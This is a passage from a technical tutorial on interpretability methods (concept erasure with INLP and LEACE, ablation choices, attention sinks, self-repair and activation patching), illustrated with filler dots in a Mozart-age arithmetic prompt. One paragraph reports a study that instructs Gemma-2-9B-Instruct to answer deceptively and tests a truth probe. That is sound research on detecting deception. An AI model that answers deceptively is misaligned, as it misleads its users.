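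They then tested INLP on classifiers trained on data where the property never varied, so the classifiers did not use it. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property was whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "no" or "never". Erasing negation should not have affected this classifier, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that it relied on negation. The random-direction control may not reveal this error, because random directions are unlikely to coincide with the few needed for the task.

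For the Mozart questions, the best protection is to choose people whose ages at death are unrelated to their occupation, century and nationality. The researcher should also check that, after the erasure, probes can still read other information from the dots, such as the number to be added. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a similar check. Removing syntactic information from a model made it only slightly worse at word-for-word translation, which needs little syntax.

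### Mean projection and LEACE

Newer erasers remove far fewer directions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on any of the usual training losses if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every class. The class averages are equal exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the labels.

For each class, mean projection removes the one direction that runs from the average of all the other examples to the average of that class. It takes a single pass.

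LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves the same guarantee with the smallest possible average change to the activations, among all transformations that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift. For a single number such as an age, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\beta \cdot (h - \mu)}{\beta \cdot \sigma}\,\sigma, \qquad \beta = \Sigma^{-1}\sigma$$

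Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations, and $\sigma$ lists the covariance of each coordinate with age. The vector $\beta$ is the direction that an ordinary least-squares probe for age would find. LEACE measures how far $h$ is from average along $\beta$, but it makes the correction along $\sigma$. The covariance of the new vector with age is then

$$\sigma - \frac{\beta \cdot \sigma}{\beta \cdot \sigma}\,\sigma = 0$$

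Projecting out $\beta$ leaves some covariance behind unless $\beta$ and $\sigma$ point the same way, which is why erasing one probe direction at a time takes so many rounds. LEACE also sets every question's reading along $\beta$ to the average, whereas projecting out $\beta$ sets it to zero, which might be a value that no real question produces.

Belrose and colleagues reran amnesic probing on BERT with 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 independent dimensions in 20 rounds, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE removed 17. The choice of method also changed which layer looked most important. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

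*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original experiments with all three methods. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT still got right and, in brackets, the percentage after removing the same number of random directions instead. The intact model scored 94.1%.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine-grained part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
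|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

This time INLP failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties. It needed more rounds than in the original study and removed 779 and 765 directions for those two, some of which must have been redundant. All three properties passed with mean projection and LEACE, which removed between 12 and 45 directions. Restoring the labels also brought accuracy back to about 97% in every case with these methods, but to only 87% for grammatical relations with INLP. These figures come from a single run, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results from other runs.

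BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. Erasing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 points with INLP but only 7 with LEACE. The size of the effect still depends on the eraser, since LEACE and mean projection differ by 7 points. Neither method solves the problem of correlated information, because anything that varies linearly with age has to change for its covariance with age to become zero.

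### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal intervention would remove all of the targeted property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues measured how close existing methods come to this in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the hidden verb must agree with "boy". The interventions were meant to remove whether the subject is singular or plural, while preserving the number of the nearer noun, "keys".

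They trained separate validation probes on data that the interventions had not used. Completeness for an erasure is

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, U)$$

where $k$ is the number of possible values, $\hat{P}$ is the validation probe's prediction after the erasure, $U$ gives every value equal probability, and $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If a probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, then $\delta = 0.3$ and $c = 1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$. Selectivity, which here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's, measures how little the prediction for the other property changes. It is also at most 1.

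At its best setting on the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. Another method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers but pushes the vector across their boundaries, so that a singular subject becomes plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Strengthening any of the methods eventually reduced selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer.

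Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because it produces unnatural vectors. Every English subject is singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on vectors that represent neither, like the ones INLP creates. Some of the low score may therefore come from the probes. But the model's later layers were never trained on such vectors either, so it is a good idea to confirm an erasure result by replacing the property with a different value. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, where its own method achieved perfect completeness.

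### The features closest to a probe's direction

A probe's direction can affect the output even when the features most similar to it have little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for whether a statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively about factual statements. Erasing the probe's direction at layer 20 switched the model's answer between "True" and "False" for 18.1% of statements.

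They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation vector into a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$, the probe's reading is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

One way to find the features behind the probe is to rank them by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's. Removing the top 16 changed 6.1% of answers. This ranking ignores $f_i$, so it can favour features that are rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their activation as well as their direction, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as erasing the whole direction. Removing 16 random features changed 0.8% of answers.

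The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. The study also tested 16 features that ranked highly both by direction and by how strongly the output responded to them. Removing these changed 12.1% of answers and took away 5.7% of the vector's length, whereas removing the features closest to the probe took away 13.9% of its length. However, the changes did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features pushed the model towards "False", so they affected the output, but the edit was not a neutral removal of information about truth. The study covers one model and mainly one layer, so the exact percentages may differ elsewhere.

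### Erasing at chosen positions

Most of these experiments erased a property wherever it occurred. To test the dots, the researcher erases the age only at their positions and leaves the question and "Answer:" unchanged.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison in BERT, using the same verb agreement task as Canby and colleagues. Erasing number at the subject noun reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the hidden verb reduced accuracy only after layer 9. We would expect this if the information moves from the noun to the verb between those layers. An eraser trained on verbs had no effect at the noun, and one trained on nouns had almost none at the verb, although probes could read number from both positions. Each position therefore needs its own eraser, for the same reason it needs its own probe.

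For the Mozart questions, the researcher would fit an eraser to each of the ten dots, check with new probes that the age is no longer decodable there, and measure accuracy on people who weren't used for fitting. There should be three comparisons:

- removing the same number of random directions at the dots,
- erasing the age at ten other positions where a probe reads it about equally well,
- applying the procedure to ten positions where the age is not decodable.

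Suppose the model gets 72% of sums right with the dots and 54% without them, as DeepSeek V3 did. Suppose also that erasing the age at the dots lowers the score to 58%, while all three comparisons leave it at 70% or more. This would be good evidence that the model uses a linear representation of the age at the dots. If the score dropped to 20% instead, the erasure would probably have damaged something else, because the model gets 54% with no dots. If erasing the age at the ten other positions lowered the score just as much, the effect would not be specific to the dots. The age might even be copied to the dots from those positions.

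### How later layers bring the property back

Erasing the age from the dots after layer 20 does not prevent layer 21 from adding it back. An attention head can copy 35 from the question mark again, or an MLP at the dots can repeat the lookup.

Elazar and colleagues tested for this kind of recovery by erasing the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and training new probes on the layers above. These probes came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. Later layers could have recovered some of the information from the special tokens that BERT adds to its input, which the researchers had not altered. They could also have recomputed the part of speech from the identity of the word.

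A property can return even when the eraser is applied at every position. After the first block of the astronomy model, the study used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from all the tokens. Within one attention step, a linear probe could read it almost as well as before. The eraser's guarantee applied only to the average over the tokens, and the individual vectors still contained enough information to rebuild the property.

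When Lasri and colleagues blocked the verb's attention to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10%, but when they blocked every token's attention to the noun, it fell by up to 40%. Much of the information about number therefore seems to have reached the verb indirectly, through other words.

An erasure at one layer can therefore come too early, so that later layers restore the age, or too late, after the answer position has received it. Belrose and colleagues address both problems by erasing at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers in order, running the model on the scrubbed activations from one layer before fitting the eraser for the next. Erasers fitted to the intact model may fail, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers produce. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while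 erasing random directions at every layer left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, so small amounts of unnecessary damage at each layer can add up to a large overestimate of how much the model uses the property.

Scrubbing the age from only the dots would stop them from passing on a linear copy of it at any layer, even if attention kept bringing it back. Other copies may exist elsewhere, so an unchanged score would only show that the model doesn't need the copies at the dots.

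## Removing whole positions by ablation

An eraser removes only the properties the researcher fitted it to, and usually only their linear traces. Ablating the dots overwrites their whole vectors, including any nonlinear copy of Mozart's age, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the model encodes it. But if accuracy then falls, it is unclear which part of the contents mattered, or whether the replacement itself caused the drop.

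Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the harm from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a combination of vectors that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion is evidence that the model uses the information.

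To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,L\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its output with $a$ in place of the activation being tested, and $L$ measures the difference between the two. Any other replacement that is independent of $x$ does at least as much harm on average as $a^*$, and the excess must be spoofing, because $a^*$ removes just as much information as the other replacement does. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the harm from $a^*$ for the median attention head or MLP was only 11% of the harm from zeros, 33% of the harm from the average activation, and 18% of the harm from a random other input's activation. Nobody has shown that these percentages carry over to token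 positions, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single type of ablation.

### Five ways to remove a position

| Replacement at the dots | What it removes | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| None (deletion) | The contents and the columns themselves | Sequence length and the distances between the remaining tokens |
| Zeros | The contents | The size of the vectors, which falls to a value the model never normally encounters |
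| Random noise of the same size | The contents | The direction of the vectors, which matches no real activation |
| Average over many questions | Whatever differs between questions | The size of the vectors, which usually shrinks |
| Activations from a random other question | Information about the current question | The model's input, which now includes information about another person |

Deleting the dots is the same as running the prompt without them, so it also moves "Answer:" ten places closer to the question. A researcher can instead delete only the cache entries and keep the original numbering, but this leaves a gap in the numbering. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) dropped old tokens from the cache so that models could process very long texts. They renumbered the remaining tokens to close the gap, and describe this as crucial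 to their method.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. A position still receives attention after its keys and values are zeroed, because a zero key gives a score of 0 with every query, and the softmax turns this into a positive weight. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that many ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B have negative scores, so a zeroed position could receive more attention than a normal one. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers had to keep more of a model intact to preserve its performance when they ablated the rest with zeros instead of averages.

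Noise of matched size avoids the problem of unusually small vectors. The noise has to replace the original vector, because adding noise to the vector would leave some of its information in place.

The average preserves whatever all the questions have in common. This is useful if the dots have some general role unrelated to Mozart, but it can also preserve information the researcher wanted to remove. If every question in the average asks the model to add 93, the average will still contain the 93. Averages also tend to be shorter than the vectors they replace. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. The researcher should compute a separate average for each dot, and can also hold the token fixed and vary only its context, as Mamidanna and colleagues did.

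Activations from another question have a realistic size and direction, but they may contain another person's age. If the dots now contain Kierkegaard's 42, the model may fail because it has the wrong age, even though it could have answered correctly without one. Results also vary with the choice of question. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found large differences between them.

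As with erasure, later layers can restore the age after a change at a single layer, so the replacement has to cover the dots' keys and values at every layer.

### Six conditions in a chess model

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) compares several of these methods on the same model. Kshirsagar first trained Qwen3-14B to analyse a chess position in five written sections and then give a move. Further training replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts, leaving the other three sections and the move in words. Finally, reinforcement learning penalised illegal moves and rewarded legal ones according to their quality.

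Kshirsagar then changed the model's input vectors at the four thought positions. The "average" condition used one vector, averaged over thoughts from 30 other boards, at all four positions. The "noise" condition used random vectors of the same size as that average. The "padding" condition replaced the thoughts with the token that normally pads short texts to a common length. The table gives the percentage of legal moves on 100 boards before and after reinforcement learning, followed by a larger test of the final model. An output is well formed if it has the required structure and contains a readable move.

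| Condition | Legal before (100 boards) | Legal after (100 boards) | Legal after (1,000 boards) | Well formed after (1,000 boards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 | 58 | 56.7 | 100 |
| Average | 48 | 58 | 56.5 | 100 |
| Noise | 48 | 60 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Removal | 44 | 57 | 54.7 | 100 |
| Padding | 39 | 53 | 46.1 | 83.3 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 | 19.0 |

The collapse must come mostly from the zeros themselves, because noise removes the contents of the thoughts just as completely and had no detectable effect even on 1,000 boards. The real thoughts also had little board-specific content to lose. Thoughts at the same position had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 across different boards, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A researcher with only the first and last rows would probably have missed this and concluded that the model relied on its thoughts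 to find legal moves.

The last column suggests that the zeros mainly disrupted the model's writing, not its knowledge of which moves were legal. With zeros, the model produced only 190 well-formed outputs on 1,000 boards, but 113 of these (59%) contained a legal move, about the same rate as for the unchanged model. However, the boards that still got a well-formed answer may have been easier than the rest. One possible cause of the disruption is that a zero vector produces a zero query at the first attention layer, unless the model adds a constant. The position then gives equal weight to everything before it, which would be very unusual for a trained model.

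Padding was meant to test whether removal did harm only by shortening the sequence, but padding did more harm than removal. The model had never been allowed to attend to padding tokens in training, so forcing it to do so created a new problem.

However, these results don't show that the model did nothing useful at the thought positions. In the average and noise conditions, the four columns still ran through every layer and could attend to the board, so these conditions test only whether the model needs the vectors it feeds back to itself. Removing the positions tests whether it needs the computation in those columns, and this lowered legality by two percentage points (p = 0.021). The model could also have made up for the missing thoughts in the three written sections that followed. The experiment couldn't show whether the thoughts help with choosing good moves, because the model chose the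 best move on only about 10% of boards, roughly what random legal moves would achieve. All the results come from one training run.

Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption, because the model kept 9 of its 58 legal moves when activations were replaced with zeros, compared with 1 of 48 before reinforcement learning. The proportion kept is larger, but the model lost its legal move on almost the same number of boards (49 after and 47 before).

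*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a Qwen3-8B model that switches between words and latent thoughts on mathematics problems. On problems the model had used latent thoughts to solve, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when zeros replaced the latent thoughts, to 90.5% when noise of the same size replaced them, and to 81.0% when the latent step was skipped. The study concludes that the latent step does important computation, but most of the evidence for a large effect comes from the zeros. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 21 problems, in which noise would have changed two answers and skipping would have changed four. Studies of other latent-thought models, including Coconut and CODI, disagree about how much the contents of the latent thoughts matter.

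### Attention sinks and very large activations

Removing a token can break a model even if the token contains no information about the task. Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-13B process a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only the latest 1,024 in its cache. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. The model needed these positions as attention sinks, which receive attention weight that isn't useful elsewhere.

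Sun and colleagues linked sinks to a few extremely large values in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest exceeds 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. When they set these values to zero at layer 2, where the values first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The values are nearly the same for every input, so they act as constants that later layers rely on and can't contain information about a particular question. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the MLP output responsible for the large values at the first token of LLaMA3 8B prevented sinks from forming. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input once the large values appear.

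Filler dots are at particular risk of this confound. In LLaMA2-7B, the large values appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" contains no full stop or line break, so the large values could appear at the first filler dot. Small changes to the prompt can also move them. In Mistral-7B, they appear at the first full stop, but *House of Cards* (2024) reports that they move to the start of the text if it begins with the special start token. Special tokens also make poor replacements. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that an end-of-sequence token inserted into a text became the strongest sink in 88 to 95% of tests on standard models. Checking one layer isn't enough, since *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks that form in the middle layers of models from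 11 families.

Before ablating the dots, a researcher should measure the size of their vectors and the attention they receive at each layer. It also helps to compare replacing the vectors with zeros to replacing them with averages. If zeros ruin the model's answers but averages don't, the dots probably supply a constant. If averages also reduce accuracy, the model more likely depends on something specific to each question.

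### Full stops and question marks

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether models use punctuation to store information about the preceding text. They trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on prompts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with the answer true, false or unknown. They tested necessity by zeroing the vectors at the full stops and question mark after one layer. They tested sufficiency, in Mamidanna and colleagues' strict sense, by zeroing the vectors at all the other positions instead.

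The punctuation was necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, but in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. GPT-2's late-layer results come mainly from the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient on its own in the last five layers. The question mark seems to be the last token of the prompt, so it may matter only because the model produces its answer there. Zeroing that position in the late layers would ruin the answer in almost any model.

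The full stops are a better test. Zeroing them harmed GPT-2 in layers 0 to 4. Sun and colleagues found GPT-2's very large values only at the first token, so the full stops were probably not acting as that kind of sink, although the training on these prompts could have changed this. Chauhan and colleagues got more specific evidence from a separate experiment. They replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with one from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" GPT-2 was most likely to give the second text's answer when they made the swap at layer 4. DeepSeek's rate of giving that answer rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20%. In both models, swapping the words of the sentence became much less effective at layer 4, as would happen if the information moved from the words to the full stop. Gemma showed almost no response to swapping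 the full stop.

Sufficiency tests with zeros need caution, because a position that is sufficient when every other position is zeroed may not be sufficient in a normal run. Chauhan and colleagues found that, at layer 4, GPT-2 answered well when only the question mark was left intact, but badly when only the full stops were zeroed, even though the question mark was still intact. Accuracy fell as they left more of the other tokens in place, and they suggest that these tokens dilute the question mark's contribution.

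### Backup computation

An ablation can also have little effect even when the ablated part matters in the normal run, because later layers can compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer in response, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

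Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads in several families of models. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

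They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, which rescales the final vector before the model computes its scores. Suppose the vector has 6 units in the direction of the correct answer and 8 at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so after rescaling to length 1 the answer's share is 0.6. If an ablation removes 3 of the 6 units, the length falls to $\sqrt{3^2 + 8^2} \approx 8.54$ and the share to 0.35. If the length had stayed at 10, the share would have fallen to 0.30. Rescaling therefore offsets part of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output.

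Models can recover across positions too. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a 10-layer model on number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. To locate the recovery, they restored the original activations at different positions. At the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times more effect than restoring an intact one. By layers 3 and 4, intact positions had the larger effect. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift. By the middle layers, the answer may no longer depend on the damaged position.

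The causal mask limits where ablating the dots can trigger backup computation. The question mark comes before the dots, so its activations are the same as in a normal run, including any copy of 35. "Answer:" comes after the dots, so the layers there can respond to the ablation by reading a copy at the question mark or retrieving the age again.

### Testing groups of positions

Copies that already exist can hide each other's importance. Suppose that the fourth and seventh dots both contain 35 and the model needs only one of them:

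| Ablated dots | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0 |
| Fourth | 71% | 1 |
| Seventh | 71% | 1 |
| Both | 55% | 17 |

Testing one dot at a time would make both look irrelevant. The interaction compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

$$I = D_{4,7} - D_4 - D_7 = 17 - 1 - 1 = 15$$

where $D$ is the drop in percentage points. A large positive interaction suggests that each dot can stand in for the other. If the fourth dot instead contained 35 and the seventh contained 93, and the model needed both, ablating either one might cost 17 points and ablating both would still cost 17. The interaction would then be $17 - 17 - 17 = -17$.

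Lasri and colleagues' results on verb agreement fit the first pattern, since blocking every route did much more harm than blocking one. But a single important position is easy to mistake for a redundant group. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on MPT-7B, perplexity was 14.99 with the first four tokens in the cache, 14.99 with only the first, and 460.29 with none. Every test that kept any of the four tokens kept the first, so these results don't show whether the four are interchangeable. Finding out would require a test that removes the first and keeps the other three.

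For the Mozart questions, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model normally up to the last dot, then replace the chosen dots' cache entries at every layer with their averages before running "Answer:". Ablating one dot then can't change the contents of the others.
2. Ablate all ten dots together. As a control, ablate ten tokens of an irrelevant sentence in the same way.
3. Ablate each dot alone, then ablate all but one. A redundant dot will have little effect in the first test, but may preserve most of the accuracy in the second.
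4. If only the whole group matters, ablate each half. If one half is enough to lower accuracy, divide it again. If neither is, there are probably copies in both, so test the 45 pairs and then larger groups that include dots from each half.
5. If ablating all ten has no effect, add other positions where a probe can read the age, such as the question mark.
6. Repeat the test of the smallest important group on new questions. Ten dots form 1,023 possible groups, so some will look important by chance.

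Even if accuracy never falls, backup computation at the answer position may be hiding the model's normal use of the age at the dots.

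## Swapping activations between two runs

After the dots are ablated, the model can still use an intact copy of 35 at the question mark to answer 128, which hides the dots' importance. Activation patching is less vulnerable to this. If the donor prompt is about Beethoven, who died at 56, the donor run's answer is 56 + 93 = 149, and a leftover copy of 35 can't push the model towards that number.

### The procedure

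Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the same model. For the Mozart question, the steps are:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one value. The target prompt asks for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and the donor prompt asks for the age at which Beethoven died plus 93. The same ten dots follow both.
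2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the target prompt and record its scores for 128 and 149.
4. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the vector at one position and layer, such as the fourth dot after layer 30, with the vector saved from the same place in the donor run.
5. Let the remaining layers run, then compare the scores for 128 and 149 with those from step 3.

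The researcher repeats the last two steps for every dot and layer to map where the swap matters, then averages the maps over many pairs of people. The model should answer both questions correctly without a swap. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) discards any item where the model gets a donor prompt wrong, since nobody knows what the activations from a failed run contain.

Patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates activations that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language. The Mozart and Beethoven prompts both contain 93, so they can't show whether the dots pass on the 93. Testing that would take a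 second set of pairs, each with the same person but different numbers to add.

Some earlier studies avoided writing a second question by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing words, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In GPT-2 Small, a few attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct answer, "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" made the heads behave the same way with the names reversed. Adding noise instead made them split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise also produced peak effects two to five times as high as word replacement did. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible.

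### Matching the prompts token by token

The activations at the donor's fourth dot must be copied into the target's fourth dot, even if the two dots are at different positions. If the name is "Mozart" (one token) in the target prompt and "Beethoven" (two tokens) in the donor prompt, everything after the name sits one position later in the donor. Copying by position number would then put the donor's third dot into the target's fourth, and the last token of the donor's question into the target's first dot. If the activations at that last token held 56, the first dot would seem to matter when it didn't.

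Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, distinguish full alignment, where every prompt has the same number of tokens with the same roles, from partial alignment, where only certain positions correspond. For prompts of different lengths, they label spans by role, so that "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. A researcher could likewise match the first dot to the first and the second to the second. But in many models the stored keys also encode each token's position, so the distances may still be slightly wrong for dots taken from a longer question. Choosing names with the same number of tokens is simpler. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps both format and length fixed so that any change in the output comes from the altered information.

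Researchers should also score each dot separately, because a total over all ten could be close to zero even if several had large effects. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections between GPT-2 Small's components by importance, once counting every effect as positive and once letting positive and negative effects at different positions cancel. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made with the same method from different samples of the data.

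### Restoring a run or corrupting one

Researchers often call one run clean and the other corrupted. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the activations they replace were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments detect different arrangements of the same parts, so they are not symmetric.

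Suppose that the corrupted prompt changes both the person and the number to be added, and that a researcher swaps one dot at a time:

| How the clean run uses two dots | Restore one dot in the corrupted run | Corrupt one dot in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs 35 from one and 93 from the other | 128 does not return | 128 is lost |
| Each supplies everything needed, and either is enough | 128 returns | 128 remains |

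Restoration misses both dots in the first row, and corruption misses both in the second. A researcher who doesn't know the arrangement should try both directions and also swap groups of dots.

With the Mozart and Beethoven prompts, a single swap tests both whether Beethoven's dots are sufficient to produce 149 and whether Mozart's dots are necessary for 128, so the researcher should record both scores. Two interchangeable dots are also harder to interpret here, because a swapped dot with 56 and an intact one with 35 can both affect the answer, and the result may fall somewhere in between.

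### Measuring how far the answer moves

A logit is the score that the model gives a token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of 149 minus the logit of 128. With invented numbers, suppose that $\Delta$ is −4 in the target run, +4 in the donor run and +1 after patching. The normalised effect is the fraction of the distance from target to donor that the patch covers:

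$$E = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{donor}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}} = \frac{1 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = \frac{5}{8} = 0.625$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change $\Delta$, and 1 means the patched run prefers 149 as strongly as the donor run does. Values can fall outside this range, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, because a patch can overshoot or push the model the other way. Such values are especially likely when the model barely distinguishes the two answers without a patch. If $\Delta$ were −0.2 in the target run and +0.3 in the donor run, a patched value of +0.8 would give an effect of 2.

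The same patch can look strong or weak depending on the metric. The table shows four possible results, counting only the probability shared between 128 and 149:

| Patched $\Delta$ | Effect in logits | Effect in probability | 149 ahead of 128? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | no |
| −1 | 0.375 | 0.26 | no |
| +1 | 0.625 | 0.74 | yes |
| +2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | yes |

A dot that adds 2 to $\Delta$ raises the probability by 0.10 if it moves the model from −4 to −2, but by 0.48 if it moves the model from −1 to +1. Counting only full swaps, in which the donor's answer becomes the model's top choice, would score the first change as 0 and the second as 1. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference when searching for important positions, because each component of a transformer adds to the logits more or less directly. They consider all-or-nothing measures better for confirming a finding,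 when the question is whether the model gives the right answer.

The choice of metric has changed which token positions look important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They computed the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the total effect at its middle tokens. With word replacement, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect on probability, but the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference.

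Probability can also miss a dot that pushes the model away from 149, because 149 already has a probability close to zero in the target run and can't drop noticeably. One attention head in GPT-2 Small makes the correct name less likely in the John and Mary sentences, and Zhang and Nanda detected it with the logit difference but not with probability.

But the logit difference can rise because of simple damage. Suppose that 128 has a logit of 20 and 149 has 16 before patching:

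| Result of the patch | Logit of 128 | Logit of 149 | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Transfer of the donor's value | 18 | 19 | +1 |
| Damage to the target's answer | 15 | 16 | +1 |

Both patches have an effect of 0.625, but the second has not raised the logit of 149. If a third number had a logit of 17, the model would output that number instead, so it helps to check the log-probability of each answer separately. To guard against damage, Thavarasa and Sukumar count a switch between two possible answers only if their combined probability is still at least 0.30. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of misleading patches, also prefers the logit difference to the share of answers that flip.

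The rank of the donor's answer among all possible next tokens can show that the output has moved toward that answer, even when it is far from a full swap. However, the same change in logits can move an answer hundreds of places where many tokens have similar scores, but not at all near the top. An answer ranked 15th may also have a tiny probability. Reporting the rank with the logit difference and the share of full swaps makes it much harder for one metric to mislead readers.

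### Why the donor's own answer matters

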